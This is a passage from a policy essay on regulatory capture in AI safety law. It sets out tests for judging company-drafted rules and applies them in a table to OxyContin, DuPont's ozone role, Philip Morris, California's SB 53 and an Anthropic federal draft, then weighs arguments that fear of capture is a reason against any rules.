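Outsiders can usefully compare the draft with the company's public position, existing law and the nearest rival bill, all of which are usually free to read. Cimino, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that any preemption of state AI safety laws should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", but the draft's preemption clause was broad. Anyone could have found that mismatch by comparing the draft with the company's published framework, without knowing anything about AI or the company's motives.

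A comparison with a poor benchmark is misleading. A company that asks for little in public will always appear consistent. A rival bill may have gaps of its own, as the FRONTIER Act does. A draft can also reuse familiar numbers for a different purpose, as Anthropic's draft did with SB 53's harm figures.

Outsiders can check which errors a safety rule prevents. A rule can fail by stopping something safe or by letting something dangerous through. A reader can go through the text of the procedure step by step and ask what happens if the official, the evaluator or the judge makes a mistake or does nothing. In Anthropic's draft, inaction at any step leaves the model on sale.

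A lopsided procedure can have a good explanation outside the text, such as another law that already covers the opposite error, or it may be an accident. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes "governance misspecification", in which a rule relies on a measurable stand-in for its real target, and careless drafting or new technology breaks the link between them. Ball (2025) gives an example in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Several rules used the computing power spent on training to identify the most advanced models. Developers then began to build "reasoning" models, which depend heavily on a further stage of training, and these fell outside many thresholds although they were plainly among the most advanced.

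To see who pays and who gains from a rule, outsiders can estimate its cost to the firm that helped write it, a mid-sized competitor and a newcomer. The thresholds and duties are in the rule's text, and the revenue figures are in company accounts. The estimate needs to be repeated for later years because, as Ball points out, a threshold that covers only giants today may eventually cover small firms too.

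Checking who gains from a rule is probably the test that misleads most often. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who noted that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for the winners is "virtually certain to succeed". A winner can also gain without anyone else losing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, well-designed safety requirements can leave both the developer of a general-purpose AI system and the firm that adapts it better off.

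The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how much an AI developer could gain. An economist thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer thought large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law to force competitors to spend as much. Both could be right, since a fixed cost is a greater burden on a smaller rival.

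Outsiders can check whether a draft rule lets anyone tighten it later. The relevant clauses set out who may change the thresholds, in which direction, and whether states may go further in the meantime. A draft that can be tightened does less damage if outsiders have misjudged everything else about it. But a legal power to tighten a rule may have no effect for years, as with the FDA's power to cut the nicotine in cigarettes.

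### Tests of the company's conduct

Outsiders can judge **what the company gave up** by comparing the new duties with what it already does and what it asked for earlier. A concession is evidence of the company's motive only if an insincere company would have refused it. Companies can inflate their opening demands so they can drop them later, and they can give up things they don't value. A concession that opponents extracted, like most of Philip Morris's, improves the law but isn't evidence of the company's good faith.

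Officials can check a firm's technical claims by asking for the data and method, then having someone with no stake in the answer repeat the work. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described why a witness's expertise is no substitute for checking each claim. At a congressional hearing on cryptocurrency, an exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company.

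However, people with no stake are scarce. Academic AI laboratories often depend on companies for money and computing power. Carpenter warns that corporate partnerships can affect universities' judgement, and he worries that inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, are too busy to take on the job. An unverifiable claim may still be true, particularly when a company has security reasons for withholding the details, so officials can reasonably give it less weight without treating it as a lie.

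Outsiders can try to find out who wrote a rule. Companies sometimes publish their proposals, and agencies publish the comments they receive. Otherwise outsiders depend on leaks, file metadata and the sponsor's answers to direct questions. A sponsor's refusal to say which groups sent text is only a mild reason for suspicion, since private bargaining is normal. Disclosure can also mislead, as when Philip Morris published a white paper on tobacco regulation that left out the clause the company cared about most.

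**Outsiders can watch what the company does once the law passes.** Court records show whether it sues over the law, and its comments on the detailed rules show what it wants changed. Its trade associations deserve as much attention, because some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that these associations generally lobby against any rules on general-purpose AI and that larger companies may have more control over them. A company could then support a law in its own name while paying an association to fight it.

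A company's lawsuit against a rule may be justified, since legislators and agencies do write bad rules. Outsiders can see how a company treats a law only after the vote, which is the main drawback of this evidence. It is still useful when the same company offers its next draft, and legislators can plan for it by setting a date to review the law.

### The tests applied to five cases

The table applies these tests to the OxyContin label, DuPont's part in the ozone treaty, Philip Morris's part in the 2009 tobacco act, SB 53, and Anthropic's federal draft. Anything after the word "Later" became clear only in hindsight. Regulators or careful outsiders could have established the rest at the time or, for the federal draft, once it leaked.

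| Test | OxyContin label, 1995 | DuPont and CFCs, 1986–88 | Philip Morris, 2000–09 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other texts | No rival text | Slower than the EPA wanted | Weaker than health groups wanted | Weaker than SB 1047, stronger than existing law | Weaker than the FRONTIER Act on blocking, but covers more models |
| Errors it prevents | None; it ignored crushed tablets | Mostly moving too fast | Mostly an overactive FDA | Concealment, but not a dangerous release | Mostly a mistaken block |
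| Who gains | Purdue's sales force. Later: sales passed $1 billion a year | Makers of substitutes. Later: these earned more than Freon | Marlboro, the market leader | Firms that already had safety frameworks | The largest developers, as costs are mostly fixed |
| What the company gave up | Nothing visible | A business worth 2 per cent of its revenue | Most of its 2001 demands | Little, as it already had a framework | It accepted compulsory evaluations and court-ordered blocks |
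| Claims that outsiders can check | No study supported the claim about abuse. Later: a Purdue study undermined it | Yes, on ozone. Later: many customers proved not to need HCFCs | Partly. Later: files revealed motives it had played down | Partly, as not every developer reported enough | Yes, on legal effects; no, on risks inside companies |
| Authorship | Undisclosed, and still unclear | Its general position was public | It published a white paper. Later: files revealed its model bills | Its letters and endorsement were public. Later: Amodei described a stronger early draft | Undisclosed until the leak |
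| Room to tighten | Yes. Later: the sentence went in 2001 | Yes. Later: governments chose 1996 as the end date | Yes, short of a ban. Later: no nicotine cap or picture warnings so far | Only through the legislature | Only through Congress, with most state routes closed |
| Conduct afterwards | Later: an affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding | Later: it urged a faster end to CFCs but defended HCFCs | Later: it sued over labelling rules | Later: it backed compulsory audits in Illinois | Not enacted. Later: Amodei called the preemption clause too broad |

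Checking the technical claim would have caught the OxyContin sentence. Most of the other tests would have been little use, because the sentence created no procedure and had no competitor. FDA staff only had to ask what evidence there was about crushed tablets. Verification matters most for a factual statement, while a bill that sets up a procedure needs a close look at its errors and defaults.

DuPont stood to profit from the Montreal Protocol and wanted to, so judging the treaty by who gained would have made it look suspect, even though it did a great deal of good. The company's profit motive could do limited damage because atmospheric scientists who didn't work for DuPont had measured the ozone loss, and governments could revise the treaty as the evidence changed. Officials got a worse answer on HCFCs, where they relied on DuPont's view of what its customers needed when they could have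 asked the customers.

Historians can learn a lot from the Philip Morris files about why the company acted, but the files add much less about what its preferred clauses would do. In 2001, health groups read the Davis bill and found the clause that would have protected the taste of cigarettes, years before researchers worked through the company's documents. If the groups had known the company's motives, they might have bargained harder or refused to bargain at all.

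Anthropic backed SB 53 and, about a year later, wrote the federal draft. The difference between them is a reason to spend less time on whether the company is trustworthy. SB 53 required little that was new from Anthropic, but it left Congress and other states free to go further, and Illinois soon did. The federal draft would have closed off most of those options. Its effects give Congress enough reason to rewrite the sections on blocking, evaluators and preemption, but they don't prove capture, since no public evidence establishes that Anthropic knowingly tilted the text against the public.

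The table makes the tests look better than they are. Anyone who fills it in knows how the first three cases ended, and warning signs are easy to see in hindsight. These cases are also famous because something dramatic happened, and nobody seems to have applied such tests to a random sample of company drafts. The true rates at which good and bad drafts pass are therefore unknown, and the 70 and 20 per cent in the invented example could greatly overstate how well the tests work.

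### Fear of capture as an argument against rules

Some writers treat the risk of capture as a reason to be wary of AI safety rules altogether. Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that the field has enormous potential for capture and that few authors have described the danger in detail. Longterm Wiki, which summarises the article, attributes the risk to complex technology, high stakes and the small number of firms that hold most of the power. Captured rules could protect those firms and create unjust barriers for smaller developers. Metcalf also reviews and criticises proposals to reduce the risk. But the article's stated aim is caution, which can mean writing rules more carefully as well as writing none.

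Dickinson, who prefers to rely on general law, argues that a badly designed technology law gives large benefits to a few big companies and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else, so the companies have more reason to organise. This argument is sound, but it applies equally to the absence of a rule. If AI companies would save billions by avoiding a safety law, then by the same reasoning we should expect them to lobby against one, and several have. Large companies can also influence general law by settling the lawsuits they expect to lose and fighting the ones likely to set a helpful precedent.

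Ball, who also distrusts a central regulator, proposes private certifiers instead. The government would authorise several of them, and AI developers that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the proposal mostly shifts the risk of capture to the certifiers, which would compete for developers' business and so have a reason to please them. Because the lawsuit protection is valuable to developers, the proposal deserves the same scrutiny as a company's bill.

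The R Street Institute, an American think tank, applies Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison may fit some coalitions, but it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong about the danger, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. Opponents of AI rules also have wealthy allies, including the investors and executives behind Leading the Future.

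Carpenter and Moss complain that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abolish a rule instead of repairing it. Suppose a rule could save 100 lives a year, but industry influence has cut this to 60. Repairing the rule would save 40 more lives a year, while abolishing it would lose the 60 it still saves. Abolition makes sense only when a rule does more harm than good and nobody can fix it.

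The sceptics have a fair point about the kind of regulator AI might get. Moss and Carpenter note in the conclusion to their book that single-industry agencies have become much less common with the rise of health, safety and environmental regulation. The old theory that established firms use their regulator to keep out competitors now fits the facts less well. An agency that dealt only with a handful of AI companies would bring back single-industry regulation. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both give the work to the Commerce Department, which deals with many industries, although a small specialist office would probably do most of it.

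Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, especially those from companies that would benefit from being believed. They also warn that such accusations can be premature while debate continues. Outsiders can test an accuser much as they test a drafter, by asking which clause is at fault, what should replace it, and who gains if no law passes. David Sacks's charge that Anthropic was using regulation to harm start-ups is a weak criticism of SB 53, because the bill places no direct duties on most start-ups. The safety advocates who attacked the October draft made a stronger case, because they named the clauses they objected to and could point to a rival bill with different ones.
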